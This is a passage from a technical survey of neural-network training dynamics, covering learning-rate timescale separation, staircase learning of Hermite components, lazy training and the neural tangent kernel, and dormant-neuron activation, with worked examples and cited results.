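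Even with a fast output layer, training can still fail if the neurons start in the wrong places. For example, suppose the target takes the values 1, −1 and 0 on three pieces, the first two equally long, and all the neurons start on the third. No choice of heights gives a lower error than setting them all to zero, and a neuron of height zero receives no gradient for its position. Marion and Berthier give this example for the limit ε → 0, but if the heights start at zero, training makes no progress at any ε.

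### Components learned one after another

When the input has many dimensions, what a fast output layer can fit depends on how far the neurons have turned towards the direction that determines the target. In *Learning time-scales in two-layers neural networks*, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou study targets y = φ(⟨u\*, x⟩), where x is a vector of d independent standard normal inputs and u\* is an unknown unit vector. The target therefore depends only on the component of x along u\*. The network is f(x) = (1/m)Σ aᵢσ(⟨uᵢ, x⟩), where each uᵢ is also a unit vector.

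They expand φ and the activation σ in Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another when their argument is standard normal. The first three are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. Call the coefficients φₖ and σₖ, and let sᵢ = ⟨uᵢ, u\*⟩ be the alignment of neuron i. When d and m are both very large, the loss splits into

½ Σₖ (φₖ − σₖ·mean(a sᵏ))²,

where the mean runs over the neurons. In high dimension random unit vectors are almost perpendicular to u\*, so every s starts near zero. Only the constant term, k = 0, can then change the output weights, and they fit it almost at once. The linear term needs s to grow first, and each higher power needs larger weights or alignments still.

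They conjecture that, for suitable activations, targets and initial weights, the network learns these components in order, and they give a time for each. On the slow clock, where the inner layer moves at speed 1, the times are of order ε for the constant, √ε·log(1/ε) for the linear component and ε^(1/(2k)) for each degree k ≥ 2. Each component after the constant appears over a period shorter than the wait before it, so the loss has long plateaus separated by sudden drops.

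The linear stage is a good test of quasi-static elimination, because elimination fails there however small ε is. By then the mean output weight is pinned at φ₀/σ₀. Let β be the factor by which the deviations of the output weights from their mean have grown, and let γ be the alignment of a neuron per unit of its initial deviation. If we keep only the linear terms,

dβ/dτ = (σ₁/ε)γ(φ₁ − cβγ),  dγ/dτ = σ₁β(φ₁ − cβγ),

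where c is σ₁ times the initial variance of the output weights, and β and γ start at 1 and 0. While the product βγ is small, β = cosh(rτ) and γ = √ε·sinh(rτ), with r = σ₁φ₁/√ε. Each variable drives the other, so both grow exponentially. Their product is about √ε·exp(2rτ)/4, which becomes of order 1 at about

τ = √ε·log(1/ε)/(4σ₁φ₁).

If γ were fixed, β would settle at a rate of σ₁cγ²/ε. For most of this stage γ is far below ε^(1/4), so that rate is far below 1/√ε, while β and γ grow at a rate of order 1/√ε. The output weights therefore lag behind their optimum for the current γ, despite their higher learning rate. The two-weight network of the previous section behaves the same way when its slow weight starts near zero. As in that network, a difference of squares stays constant, here εβ² − γ². The alignments end at order ε^(1/4) and the output weights at order ε^(−1/4).

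Berthier, Montanari and Zhou derived the first two stages by matched asymptotic expansions, a standard but non-rigorous method that solves a simplified system on each timescale and joins the solutions where they overlap. Gerbelot and Mourrat proved these stages in July 2026, assuming infinitely many neurons, alignments that start at exactly zero, bounded initial output weights, and positive Hermite coefficients for both the target and the activation. Under these assumptions, the network fits the constant component to a precision close to ε within about ε·log(1/ε)/σ₀². It fits any fixed fraction (less than one) of the linear component within a time whose ratio to the value of τ above is arbitrarily close to one. Fitting the linear component to a relative precision of ε^(1/4) takes time of the same order, √ε·log(1/ε), but with a larger constant.

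Gerbelot and Mourrat solve the idealized equations almost explicitly and show that the true trajectory stays inside a tube around that solution. The tube's width grows with β, but the ratio of the width to β shrinks with a power of ε. They cannot use Tikhonov's estimate because the output weights are not at their optimum.

### Why the learned components stay in the equations

For the quadratic and higher components, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou analysed a model containing only the component being learned. The choice of starting size stands in for everything learned earlier. They proved a learning time of ε^(1/(2k)) for this model under certain conditions on the starting values. Under other conditions, the model's neurons lose their alignment and never learn the component.

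Gerbelot and Mourrat show why the earlier components cannot be dropped. After the linear stage, the remaining linear error, φ₁ − σ₁·mean(as), is only of order ε^(1/4), but the equation for a multiplies it by s/ε. The term that drives the quadratic component is proportional to s²/ε. Since s is also of order ε^(1/4), the two terms are the same size. The linear error acts as a restoring force that keeps the linear component fitted while the weights keep changing.

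The replacement equations hold mean(a) and mean(as) exactly fixed, using two time-dependent coefficients that act as Lagrange multipliers. The paper proves that the solution stays close to a simplified version of the full dynamics on the timescale ε^(1/4), as long as the rescaled weights remain bounded. In simulations at ε = 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, the model that drops the learned components starts learning much too early. A small fraction of the neurons grow very large to fit the quadratic component, and the rest rearrange to preserve what the network has already learned. The proof covers the start of this stage but does not show that the network completes it.

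The third kind of freezing claim, that a movement does not matter, fails here. The constant and linear fits hardly change during the quadratic stage, so they look frozen, but the forces that keep them fixed still affect when the next component appears and which neurons learn it.

### When the stages become visible

The table gives the three times on the slow clock, with all constants set to 1.

| ε | Constant: ε·log(1/ε) | Linear: √ε·log(1/ε) | Quadratic: ε^(1/4) |
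|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.00092 | 0.092 | 0.100 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00000018 | 0.0018 | 0.010 |

At ε = 10⁻⁴, the constant component is learned much earlier than the others, but the linear and quadratic times differ by only 9%. They differ by a factor of 5.4 at ε = 10⁻⁸, and reaching a factor of ten requires ε of about 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. At ε = 10⁻³, the formulas give the wrong order, 0.22 for linear and 0.18 for quadratic, because ε is too large for them to apply. If σ₁φ₁ = 1, the factor of ¼ in the linear time widens the ratios at 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁸ to about 4 and 22.

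Training also takes longer on the output layer's timescale when the ratio ε is small. At ε = 10⁻⁸, learning the quadratic component takes a million time units, compared with 18 for the constant component.

Simulations agree with this. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou compared ε = 10⁻³ with 10⁻⁶ and found well-separated phases for a quadratic target at 10⁻⁶, but they could not readily observe higher degrees. In their formula, the cubic time is ε^(−1/12) times the quadratic time, so a tenfold separation needs an ε of about 10⁻¹², and the same separation for the next degree needs about 10⁻²⁴. A clean staircase of many components describes the limit of small ε, and one should not expect to see it at the learning-rate ratios people use.

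The order can also fail for reasons unrelated to ε. If σₖ is zero, the network never learns the component of degree k. If the target has no constant or linear part, alignments that start at exactly zero stay there, because only the linear term can move them away from zero.

These results also take the dimension d and the width m to infinity before taking ε to zero. For finite networks, Berthier, Montanari and Zhou bound the error up to time T by a constant times (1/√d + 1/√m)·exp(M′T(1+T)²/ε²), where M′ depends on the problem. Gerbelot and Mourrat point out that this bound is informative on the relevant timescales only if d and m grow exponentially with 1/ε. The bound is probably very pessimistic, since in simulations at ε = 1 and 10⁻³, networks with ten neurons already had roughly the predicted loss curves, and networks with fifty matched them better. Marion and Berthier's theorem holds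 for a fixed number of neurons, but it requires a one-dimensional target and an extremely small ε.

### Solving for the output layer exactly

Setting ε to zero is one way to avoid a threshold for it. *Ultra-fast feature learning for the training of two-layer neural networks* (Barboni, Peyré and Vialard, 2025) studies variable projection, an algorithm that keeps the output weights at their optimum by solving their regression exactly at every step, and applies gradient descent only to the features. Each step takes more computation because it includes a full linear regression.

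They describe a very wide network by the distribution μ of its features, and they penalize the output weights with strength λ. Their main assumption is that another network of the same form, the teacher, generated the data. They also assume that two different teachers never produce the same function. The second assumption holds for ordinary neurons with a bias if the activation is not a polynomial and the inputs can fall anywhere in the input space. They then ask whether the trained features come to be distributed like the teacher's.

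As λ goes to zero, the reduced problem becomes finding the features that can reproduce the teacher with the smallest output weights. The objective is ∫(dν/dμ)²dμ, where ν is the teacher's distribution of features multiplied by its output weights. Suppose there are two kinds of feature, each with a total weight of ½ in the teacher. The objective is 1 if the network splits its features evenly between the two kinds, 2.8 if only a tenth of its features are of one kind, and 25 if only a hundredth are. All three networks fit the data perfectly, so their training error is the same, but the penalty on the output weights is smallest for the even split because scarce features need large weights.

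Barboni and colleagues show that at λ = 0 the distribution of features follows an equation called ultra-fast diffusion, in which features spread faster where they are scarcer. Using earlier results on that equation, they prove that the distribution converges to the teacher's at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks exponentially with time. For a fixed positive λ, they prove a slower, algebraic rate, meaning that the error shrinks as a power of time. This slower rate is proved only for positive teacher weights and a penalty that is zero at the teacher's total weight, which excludes the usual squared penalty. They also prove, under regularity assumptions, that the dynamics at positive λ approach ultra-fast diffusion as λ goes to zero.

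Unlike most convergence proofs, these results give rates for learning features, but they have two restrictions. First, the exponential rate applies to an idealized, infinitely wide network. A finite set of features usually cannot reproduce the teacher exactly, and the objective at λ = 0 is then infinite. Second, Barboni and colleagues present variable projection as the formal limit of training with a very fast output layer, but they give no error bound for positive ε.

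Such a bound would be hardest to get at λ = 0, where the theorem's rate is best. With a squared penalty, the curvature in the output weights is at least 2λ, so Tikhonov's condition can hold for λ > 0. At λ = 0, with infinitely many features, some combinations of output weights have an arbitrarily small effect on the output. The curvature then has no positive lower bound, so there is no single contraction rate to compare with ε. Variable projection performs the elimination itself, so an engineer who runs it can rely on that step, but someone who trains both layers by gradient descent with a small ε can't infer the exponential rate from this theorem.

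### Layer-wise training

A simpler approach is layer-wise training, which freezes one layer at a time. The inner layer learns first, while the output layer stays at its initial values. The output layer is then fitted with the inner layer frozen, which is a linear regression. Berthier, Montanari and Zhou describe a version in which the first phase is a single gradient step, which makes it possible to characterize the final error on new data precisely. Researchers have used other versions to bound how many samples a network needs to find the relevant directions in its input.

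As in LoRA, the freezing is part of the algorithm and introduces no approximation error, but there is no bound on how far the algorithm departs from ordinary training. In the limit ε → 0, the output layer is refitted continually as the features move. Gerbelot and Mourrat describe ε as interpolating between ordinary gradient flow and layer-wise training, but layer-wise training fits the output layer only once, after the features have stopped moving.

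A single neuron illustrates the difference. Suppose the target jumps from 0 to 1 at x = ½, and the network is one sharp step of height a at position u, with no constant term. If a is frozen, the gradient flow moves u right at speed a²/2 when u is left of the jump, and left at speed a(2 − a)/2 when u is right of it. For a between 0 and 2, the neuron reaches the jump from either side. If a is negative or greater than 2, the second speed is negative, so the neuron moves right on both sides and continues past the jump. Fitting a afterwards does not move it back. If a is instead refitted continually, it stays between 0 and 1, and the neuron reaches the jump from any starting point. In Marion and Berthier's setup, where the heights start at zero, a layer-wise scheme would never move a neuron.

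Layer-wise training also removes the feedback that makes the linear stage fast. With the output weights frozen at order 1, the alignments grow in proportion to time instead of exponentially. At ε = 10⁻⁸, with σ₁φ₁ and the frozen weights equal to 1, they reach ε^(1/4) = 0.01 at a slow time of 0.01, about 22 times the 0.00046 that joint training needs. Because the output weights have not grown, alignments of that size are still far too small to express the linear component during the first phase. The staircase of components depends on both layers changing together, so a proof that freezes one of them cannot give its timing. Marion and Berthier regard the two-timescale regime as a refinement of layer-wise training because both layers can move throughout, as they do in practice.

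## When do all the weights move too little to matter?

The results so far require one group of weights to change more slowly than another. In lazy training, all the weights may change at the same speed. Together they change the output enough to fit the data, but each moves so little that the derivative of the output with respect to the weights stays almost constant. The analyst can therefore treat this derivative as frozen, but must still let the weights move, because the output would never change if they were fixed.

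### Comparing two rates of change

Chizat and colleagues derive their criterion from a single gradient step. Let f(w) be the vector of the model's outputs, Df its first derivative, D²f its second derivative, y the targets and F = ½‖f(w) − y‖² the loss. A step of size η from the starting weights w₀ has two effects:

- The loss falls by a fraction of about η‖∇F‖²/F.
- The derivative Df changes by a fraction of at most η‖∇F‖·‖D²f‖/‖Df‖.

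The linear approximation is good if the loss falls a lot while the derivative hardly changes. The gradient ∇F has a size of roughly ‖Df‖·‖f − y‖, so dividing the second fraction by the first gives, apart from a factor of 2,

κ = ‖f(w₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(w₀)‖ / ‖Df(w₀)‖².

This κ is unrelated to the contraction rate in the earlier sections. Training is lazy if κ is much smaller than 1, though it can also be lazy when κ is large.

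Multiplying the output by α multiplies ‖D²f‖ by α and ‖Df‖² by α², so κ becomes (1/α)·‖αf(w₀) − y‖·‖D²f(w₀)‖/‖Df(w₀)‖². If the initial output is zero, κ shrinks like 1/α. Otherwise, αf(w₀) grows in proportion to α, which offsets the 1/α factor and keeps κ from approaching zero. This is why experiments on lazy training often subtract the initial output from the model.

For example, suppose the one-weight model α(w² − 1) starts at w = 1 and its output has to reach the target 1. Here Df = 2 and D²f = 2, so κ = 1/(2α).

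| α | κ | Final weight | Final weight, linearized model | Change in the derivative | Largest gap between the two outputs during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.414 | 1.5 | 41% | 0.135 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.0488 | 1.05 | 4.9% | 0.016 |
| 100 | 0.005 | 1.00499 | 1.005 | 0.5% | 0.0016 |

In every row the output goes from 0 to 1. Chizat and colleagues divide the loss by α² so that training takes about the same time at every α. In this example, the linearized output is 1 − exp(−4t) for every α. The approximation works only because the weight moves so little. The weight is not slow in the sense of the previous two sections, because it finishes moving when the output finishes fitting and there is no other group of weights to compare it with.

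### How long the linear approximation lasts

Their theorem from the first section assumes that the initial output is zero, that Df changes at a bounded rate near any given point, and that the gradient of the loss changes at a bounded rate everywhere. The weights then move by order 1/α but end up only order 1/α² away from the weights of the linearized model, and the two models' outputs differ by order 1/α. The loss does not have to be convex, but the constants in these bounds can grow exponentially with the training time.

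For squared loss the growth is slower. After K steps of a suitable size, the gap between the outputs is at most about K²κ times the initial error. With κ = 0.01, this bound equals the initial error after only ten steps.

A bound that holds for all time needs more. The loss must be strongly convex, and small changes in the weights must be able to produce any small change in the training outputs, which means that the smallest singular value σ of Df(w₀) is positive. With squared loss and zero initial output, the theorem then requires

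α > 32‖y‖ · ‖Df(w₀)‖ · Lip(Df) / σ³,

where Lip(Df) is the fastest rate at which Df changes. In the one-weight example this means α > 16. In a larger model, some combination of outputs may be ten times harder to change, and the threshold is then a thousand times higher. If the model has too few weights to fit every output, lazy training still converges for large α, but usually to a local minimum.

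### Why a wide network can be lazy

Suppose a two-layer network f(x) = s·Σ aⱼσ(uⱼ·x) has m neurons, an output multiplier s and random starting weights of order 1. With s = 1/√m, the derivative of the output with respect to each weight is of order 1/√m. If every weight moves by 1/√m in the direction that brings the output closer to its target, each neuron contributes a change of order 1/m, and the m contributions add up to a change of order 1. The second-order terms add up to only m · (1/√m) · (1/m) = 1/√m. With 10,000 neurons, each weight moves by about 0.01, and the second-order terms account for about 1% of the change in the output.

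With s = 1/m, called the mean-field scaling, each derivative is of order 1/m, so the weights have to move by order 1, and the second-order terms matter at any width. Chizat and colleagues express this as a bound on the average κ. When the neurons' initial outputs average to zero, it is at most a constant times 1/√m + 1/(ms). Both terms vanish as m grows if s = 1/√m, but the second stays at 1 if s = 1/m.

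The usual way to describe the lazy limit is the neural tangent kernel, which Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced in 2018:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where the gradients are with respect to the weights. The kernel measures how much a training step on x′ changes the output at x. Under gradient flow on ½Σ(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)², the output obeys

df(x)/dt = −Σ K(x, xᵢ)(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ).

If K is constant, this equation is linear and training amounts to kernel regression, a classical method with fixed features. For the two-layer network with s = 1/√m, K is an average over neurons. When m is large, K starts close to its expected value and stays there because no neuron moves far. Kernel drift, the change in K during training, is therefore a direct sign that training is not lazy.

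*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes how a finite network of fixed width can be lazy or learn features, depending on its output scale. Networks with standard random initialization become lazy as all their layers widen. The maximal update parameterization, or μP, instead uses the mean-field scaling in the output layer and the standard scaling elsewhere, so that features keep changing as width grows. Engineers like μP because a learning rate tuned on a narrow model also works on a wide one.

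### When only some layers are linear

A model can be linear in its weights even if some of them move a long way. *Phase Diagram of Initial Condensation for Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) distinguishes two lazy regions for wide two-layer networks. In one, the relative change of the whole parameter vector goes to zero as the width grows, while in the other only the relative change of the input weights does. The second kind still behaves like a linear model because its output is linear in the output weights however far they move, so only the input weights, which enter nonlinearly, have to stay near their starting values.

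Li, Luo and Zhou (2024), in *Demystifying Lazy Training of Neural Networks from a Macroscopic Viewpoint*, extend the analysis to networks with several hidden layers of width m. They multiply the initial standard deviation of each layer's weights by √m and take the product over all layers. They also call this product κ, but a large value means lazy training, so we call it S here. If S grows like any positive power of m, then for a wide enough network with a suitable smooth activation, the training loss falls exponentially and the norm ratio of every layer goes to zero. This includes the usual kernel limit, where S = √m.

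Their bounds put the norm ratio at most of order 1/S for the first and last layers, and of order 1/(S√m) for the m × m matrices between them. For m = 10,000 and S = 100, that is 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants that depend on the depth and the data. The middle matrices have many more entries, so the same absolute movement is a smaller fraction of their norm. But if all the layers have the same scale, each contributes to the kernel at the same order, so freezing the middle layers because their norm ratios are small would remove a large part of what the network learns.

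Residual networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input, allow every layer to be linear while the network as a whole is not. Suppose there are L blocks and block ℓ computes

hℓ = hℓ₋₁(1 + zℓ/√L),

with every zℓ starting at zero. With 100 blocks, moving each z to 0.1 multiplies the input by 1.01¹⁰⁰ ≈ 2.70. The linearization of the whole network at the start predicts a factor of 2. In deeper networks each z can move less, by 1/√L, but the factor approaches 2.718 and the prediction stays at 2. Each block is exactly linear in its own weight, and the error comes from ignoring how earlier blocks change the input to later ones.

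Benning, Nourdin and Peccati (2026) call such blocks "locally linearized" in *Correlated initialization of deep residual networks* and give a heuristic for when they arise. At initialization, independent random contributions of size 1/√L partly cancel and sum to order 1. The changes made by training line up across layers, so each block's weights need to move by only about 1/√L to change the hidden representations by order 1. The second-order terms then sum to about 1/√L and vanish as depth grows.

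Chizat (2025), in *The Hidden Width of Deep ResNets*, proves a version of this for blocks with M units each, whose summed output is multiplied by α/(LM). If α is of order 1, the weights move by order 1 and the blocks stay nonlinear. If α is large, the weights move by order 1/α and the network follows a limit in which each block is linear in its weights. After a fixed number of steps the error is at most a constant times

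1/α + 1/L + α/√(LM).

The last term appears because a large α also amplifies the random contributions at initialization. The theorem assumes smooth units whose initial outputs average to zero. With L = 100 and M = 1,000, the best α is about 18, which makes the first and last terms both about 0.056. The linear description therefore becomes accurate only slowly as networks grow.

It is less clear whether practitioners should avoid this regime. In *Don't be lazy*, Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers with 2 to 128 layers and multiplied each block's output by either L^(−1/2), which makes the blocks lazy in the limit, or L⁻¹, which does not. The best learning rate stayed the same across depths only with L⁻¹. In models with 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, L⁻¹ scaling used 11.8% less computation than μP at the best shape and 34.4% less at 179 layers. But μP does not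 rescale the blocks with depth, so deep models trained with it also had poorly tuned settings, and the savings do not measure the effect of laziness alone. Benning and colleagues point to earlier experiments that slightly favoured L^(−1/2). Their own test of 1,000-layer networks on handwritten digits was inconclusive.

Leaving the lazy regime does not guarantee rich features. In *Early learning in large residual networks*, Narovlansky and Hanin (2026) find that the output of a mean-field residual network with simple blocks and many input dimensions can learn only a linear function of the input early in training.

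### What lazy networks fail to learn

Chizat and colleagues trained two-layer ReLU networks on data generated by a teacher network with three neurons. In two dimensions, with 15 examples and 20 neurons, both small and large initial weights led to almost zero training loss, but the lazy network, which started with large weights, did not find the teacher's directions as the other network did. In 100 dimensions, with 1,000 examples and 50 neurons, the test loss rose with the size of the initial weights until it levelled off at that of the linearized model. With the size of the initial weights fixed, widening the network raised the test error under the 1/√m scaling, while under the 1/m scaling the error stayed fairly close to zero.

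They also tested image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. As they raised α from 1 to 10⁷, the accuracy of a VGG-11 network fell and then levelled off. To see whether greater width would help, they trained VGG-11 with eight times as many channels and ResNet-18 with seven times as many, both at α = 10⁷.

| Network | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Wide VGG-11, standard | 99.9% | 89.7% |
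| Wide VGG-11, linearized | 61.0% | 61.7% |
| Wide ResNet-18, standard | 99.4% | 91.0% |
| Wide ResNet-18, linearized | 55.0% | 56.7% |

To check linearity, they measured the share of ReLU units that were active on the same inputs before and after training. In the linearized networks, it was 100%. This measurement takes little compute and can stand in for measuring kernel drift, because the derivative of a ReLU network depends on which units are active.

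The gap of 28 to 34 points in test accuracy overstates how much accuracy is lost by fixing the features. The linearized networks had enough parameters to fit the training images but did not fit them. Chizat and colleagues attribute this to poor conditioning, which made some directions in the outputs very slow to learn. A different method with fixed random features had reached 84.2%. The results show that ordinary training of these networks was far from lazy, but they do not separate the accuracy lost to a fixed derivative from the accuracy lost to slow optimization. The small two-dimensional experiment separates the two better, because both networks fitted their data.

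### Leaving the lazy regime late

None of these theorems includes weight decay, which can end a lazy phase long after a network has fitted its data. Take f = a₁u₁x₁ + a₂u₂x₂, with a single training example x = (2, 1) and target 2, when the true rule is y = x₁. Both a's start at 0 and both u's at 10, all four weights have the same learning rate, and the weight decay is λ = 0.01. The kernel is

K(x, x′) = (a₁² + u₁²)x₁x₁′ + (a₂² + u₂²)x₂x₂′,

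which starts at 100 times the ordinary dot product. By about t = 0.01, gradient flow has almost fitted the example, with coefficients a₁u₁ ≈ 0.8 and a₂u₂ ≈ 0.4. On new inputs with independent standard normal components, the expected squared error is 0.2.

Weight decay then shrinks the u's, and each u² − a² falls exactly as 100·exp(−2λt). At t = 100 the kernel has shrunk by 86%, but the test error is still 0.20. The error falls to about 0.18 at t = 200, 0.06 at t = 300 and 0.01 at t = 400. By then the kernel gives the first input about ten times as much weight as the second. Once the u's are no longer large, weight decay in effect penalizes |a₁u₁| + |a₂u₂|, which favours the true coefficients (1, 0) over (0.8, 0.4).

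Kernel drift can therefore mislead if one measures only the kernel's size. Until about t = 100, the kernel shrinks almost uniformly, which affects how fast the network would learn but hardly changes its predictions. The predictions change when the kernel's shape changes, so one should remove the kernels' overall scale before comparing them.

A network can generalize late without leaving the lazy regime. Musat's two-weight model and the models Kim studies are linear in their parameters, so their kernels never change, yet their test error falls late. A freezing test can show whether late improvement depends on leaving the lazy regime. The test fixes the derivative at its initial value and trains the resulting linearized model with the same weight decay. Musat's model still improves late, because the linearized model is the model itself, but in the four-weight example the linearized model's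 test error stays near 0.2 however long training runs.

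## Can a separation of speeds arise without being imposed?

Even when all the weights share one learning rate, some can move much faster than others. In the two-weight network f = au from the earlier sections, u then moves at a/u times the speed of a. Suppose the target is 1, a starts at 0 and u starts at 3. During training, a/u rises from 0 to only 0.11, and u grows by 0.6%. If u starts at 0.1 instead, a/u rises to almost 1 and u grows tenfold.

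In this network, rescaling the weights has the same effect as changing their learning rates. Suppose u learns at ε times the rate of a. The rescaled weights A = ε^(1/4)a and U = ε^(−1/4)u have the same product as a and u, and both follow gradient flow at the same rate, √ε. A run with ε = 0.0001 and u starting at 1 is therefore equivalent, after rescaling time, to a run with equal rates and U starting at 10. The earlier condition for freezing u, that ε be much smaller than u₀⁴, now requires U₀ to be much larger than 1.

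When a network multiplies weights together, the gradient of each weight is proportional to the size of the others. If all of a neuron's weights start near zero, their gradients are also small, so the neuron hardly changes while larger neurons learn.

### Dormant and active neurons

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, build a theory of training on this effect. They study two-layer networks f(x) = Σ aᵢσ(wᵢ·x) with σ(0) = 0, whose weights all start at a small scale α. The loss of these networks also tends to fall like a staircase. The paper's algorithm approximates gradient flow by alternating between two steps.

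In the first step, the neurons that have already grown, called active, sit at a local minimum of the loss, and the algorithm holds them there. This fixes the residual r(x), the difference between the target and the output. The remaining neurons are dormant, meaning that their weights are too small to affect the residual, so they evolve independently of one another. Each one increases its utility U, the average of r(x)·aσ(w·x) over the data, which measures how well its output correlates with the remaining error. If θ stands for all the weights of one neuron, its norm grows as

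d‖θ‖/dt = κ‖θ‖^(κ−1)·U(θ/‖θ‖),

where κ is the number of weights multiplied together in the neuron's output near zero. For ReLU or tanh neurons, κ = 2. The first dormant neuron to reach a norm of 1 becomes active.

In the second step, the algorithm freezes the dormant neurons and trains the enlarged active set until it converges. The new residual changes the dormant neurons' utilities, and the first step repeats. The active neurons are thus the fast group, which the algorithm eliminates quasi-statically, and the dormant neurons are the slow group.

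For example, take f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂ with uncorrelated inputs of variance 1. The targets for the products u₁v₁ and u₂v₂ are 2 and 1, and all four weights start at 0.001. The algorithm predicts that the pairs activate at about t = log(1000)/2 ≈ 3.5 and t = log(1000) ≈ 6.9. In the exact solution, the first product reaches 90% of its target at t = 4.2, when the second is at 0.4% of its own. Treating the second pair as frozen at zero works well until then, even though its weights have grown 65-fold. Dormant weights can therefore change a great deal relative to their size while barely affecting the output.

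The second product reaches 10% of its target at t = 5.8, so the plateau between the two drops lasts about 1.6 time units. With starting weights of 10⁻⁶, the plateau lasts 5.1 time units, but the drops take as long as before.

### How long a neuron stays dormant

The wait depends strongly on κ. In a network with squared activations, or in an attention head whose key, query and value are single vectors, three weights multiply together and κ = 3. The table gives the time a neuron takes to reach a norm of 1 if κU stays at 1.

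| Starting norm | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3 | 9 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 999 |
| 0.000001 | 13.8 | about 1,000,000 |

Kunin and colleagues argue that a dormant neuron turns much faster than it grows, because its direction changes at a speed proportional to ‖θ‖^(κ−2) and its norm at a speed proportional to ‖θ‖^(κ−1). But the norm's relative growth rate is also proportional to ‖θ‖^(κ−2). For κ = 2, a neuron aligns with the residual in a time of order 1 and activates in a time of order log(1/α), so the two timescales separate as α shrinks, but only slowly. In the table's units, an activation time of 100 requires a starting norm of about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. For κ = 3, both times grow like 1/α, and alignment takes up a fixed share of the activation time however small α is. Kunin and colleagues prove in the paper's appendix that, as α goes to zero, alignment becomes instantaneous relative to the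 activation time only if κ = 2.

### Proofs and conjectures for vanishing initialization

The example above is a diagonal linear network, in which each input has its own pair of weights. Scott Pesme and Nicolas Flammarion had already worked out the sequence of plateaus and jump times that gradient flow follows for these networks as α goes to zero. Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm produces the same sequence in this limit if the inputs satisfy a standard condition that rules out unexpected linear dependencies.

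The proof allows for neurons that become dormant again, so a neuron can leave the frozen set and later return to it. When inputs are correlated, fitting a second coefficient can push the first back to zero. If the first coefficient then has to change sign, its weights must return to their starting values on the way, because u² − v² is constant under gradient flow.

For fully connected linear networks, the paper only conjectures that the network learns one rank at a time, in an order and at times given by explicit formulas. Simulations closely match this conjecture. The analysis tracks rank-one components rather than single neurons, because inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between the two layers leaves the function unchanged.

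The paper also applies the algorithm to linear attention and to a network with squared activations that learns modular addition. The theory predicts that the modular addition network learns the frequencies in its input encoding from strongest to weakest, and a simulation with three frequencies of strength 10, 5 and 2.5 followed this order. For a given dormant norm, the predicted minimum wait is proportional to the inverse cube of the strength, so halving the strength makes the minimum eight times as long. The actual wait can be longer because the prediction assumes instantaneous alignment, which fails for κ = 3. The analysis also assumes that all the neurons for one frequency activate together. Kunin and colleagues left open a general proof of convergence to gradient flow, and they note that real loss curves are not always visibly stepwise.

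### One new neuron among pretrained ones

A neuron with small weights can also be the fast one. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, consider a target that is a sum of m + 1 ReLU neurons with standard normal inputs. Pretraining has already found m of the hidden weight vectors, and the last one starts in a random direction with a small norm α. They keep the output weights at their optimum throughout, which imposes one separation of speeds, and a second then arises among the hidden neurons.

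For a ReLU neuron with input weights w and output weight a, the loss L satisfies w·∇_wL = a·∂L/∂a. When a is optimal, the right-hand side is zero, so w can turn but its length doesn't change. To make the same contribution as a neuron of length 1, a neuron of length α needs an output weight 1/α times as large. This makes the gradient on w 1/α times as large too, and turning a vector of length α through a given angle takes α times as much movement. The direction therefore changes 1/α² times as fast. In the paper's experiments, the entries of the new neuron were typically 1,000 times smaller than those of the pretrained ones, so its direction would change about a million times as fast.

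In *Alternating Gradient Flows*, a small neuron learns slowly because its output weight is also small. The new neuron in these experiments also starts with an output weight near zero, but the imposed separation allows that weight to become large immediately. Without the separation, the neuron would start out dormant.

The limit theorem covers a fixed period T, with time rescaled so that the new neuron turns at a normal speed. In the limit as α goes to zero, the pretrained neurons stay exactly where they were, and the new neuron follows gradient flow on the reduced loss. The theorem assumes that, for all small α, the trajectories stay in one compact set on which the regression for the output weights has a unique solution. This keeps the curvature of the fast problem away from zero, as Tikhonov's theorem requires. Boursier and Flammarion prove that, with high probability, the trajectories stay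 in such a set in their setting.

Their main result concerns this limit and assumes that the target's weight vectors are perpendicular unit vectors, m is large enough, the input dimension d is at least a constant times m², and there are at least a constant times d training examples. With high probability, the new neuron then converges to the missing feature exponentially fast after a delay of order m. Learning all m + 1 features from scratch would need at least on the order of md examples. The condition on d makes it likely that the random starting direction avoids the reduced loss's spurious local minima.

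The pretrained neurons' hidden weights stay fixed, but their output weights first change to compensate for the missing feature. With m = 20 and a new neuron perpendicular to the target's features, the regression gives each pretrained neuron an output weight of about 1.04, instead of the correct value of 1. The new neuron, rescaled to unit length, gets about 0.04, or roughly 1/m. This small weight explains the delay, because the new neuron's speed is proportional to its output weight.

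The experiments used m = 20, d = 500, 4,000 examples and a learning-rate ratio of 0.001. Two-timescale fine-tuning learned the new feature and left the pretrained ones almost intact. Full fine-tuning with equal rates also reached almost zero training loss, but it distorted the pretrained features and did worse on test data. The distorted features still had a cosine similarity of about 99.7% with the originals, but even this small change harmed predictions. Penalizing the distance between the hidden weights and their pretrained values also worked well, so the features can be protected without a large difference in speed. Two-timescale fine-tuning and the penalty both needed substantially more epochs than the other methods to reach their best test loss.

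### Fast alignment and slow unlearning

The direction of the hidden weights is also the fast variable in *Dichotomy of Feature Learning and Unlearning*, but there the output weights are slow. The paper studies a very wide two-layer network whose target depends on a single direction in the input. The hidden weight vectors have a fixed length, and all the output weights start at the same value ā. Two numbers then describe the network: the alignment R of the neurons with the target's direction, and their common output weight a. They obey

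dR/dτ = ½a(1 − R²)(2S′(R) − aT′(R)),  da/dτ = S(R) − aT(R).

S measures how strongly a neuron's output correlates with the target, and T measures how strongly two neurons' outputs correlate with each other. Both are zero at R = 0, where training starts. So a does not change at first, while R grows at a rate proportional to a.

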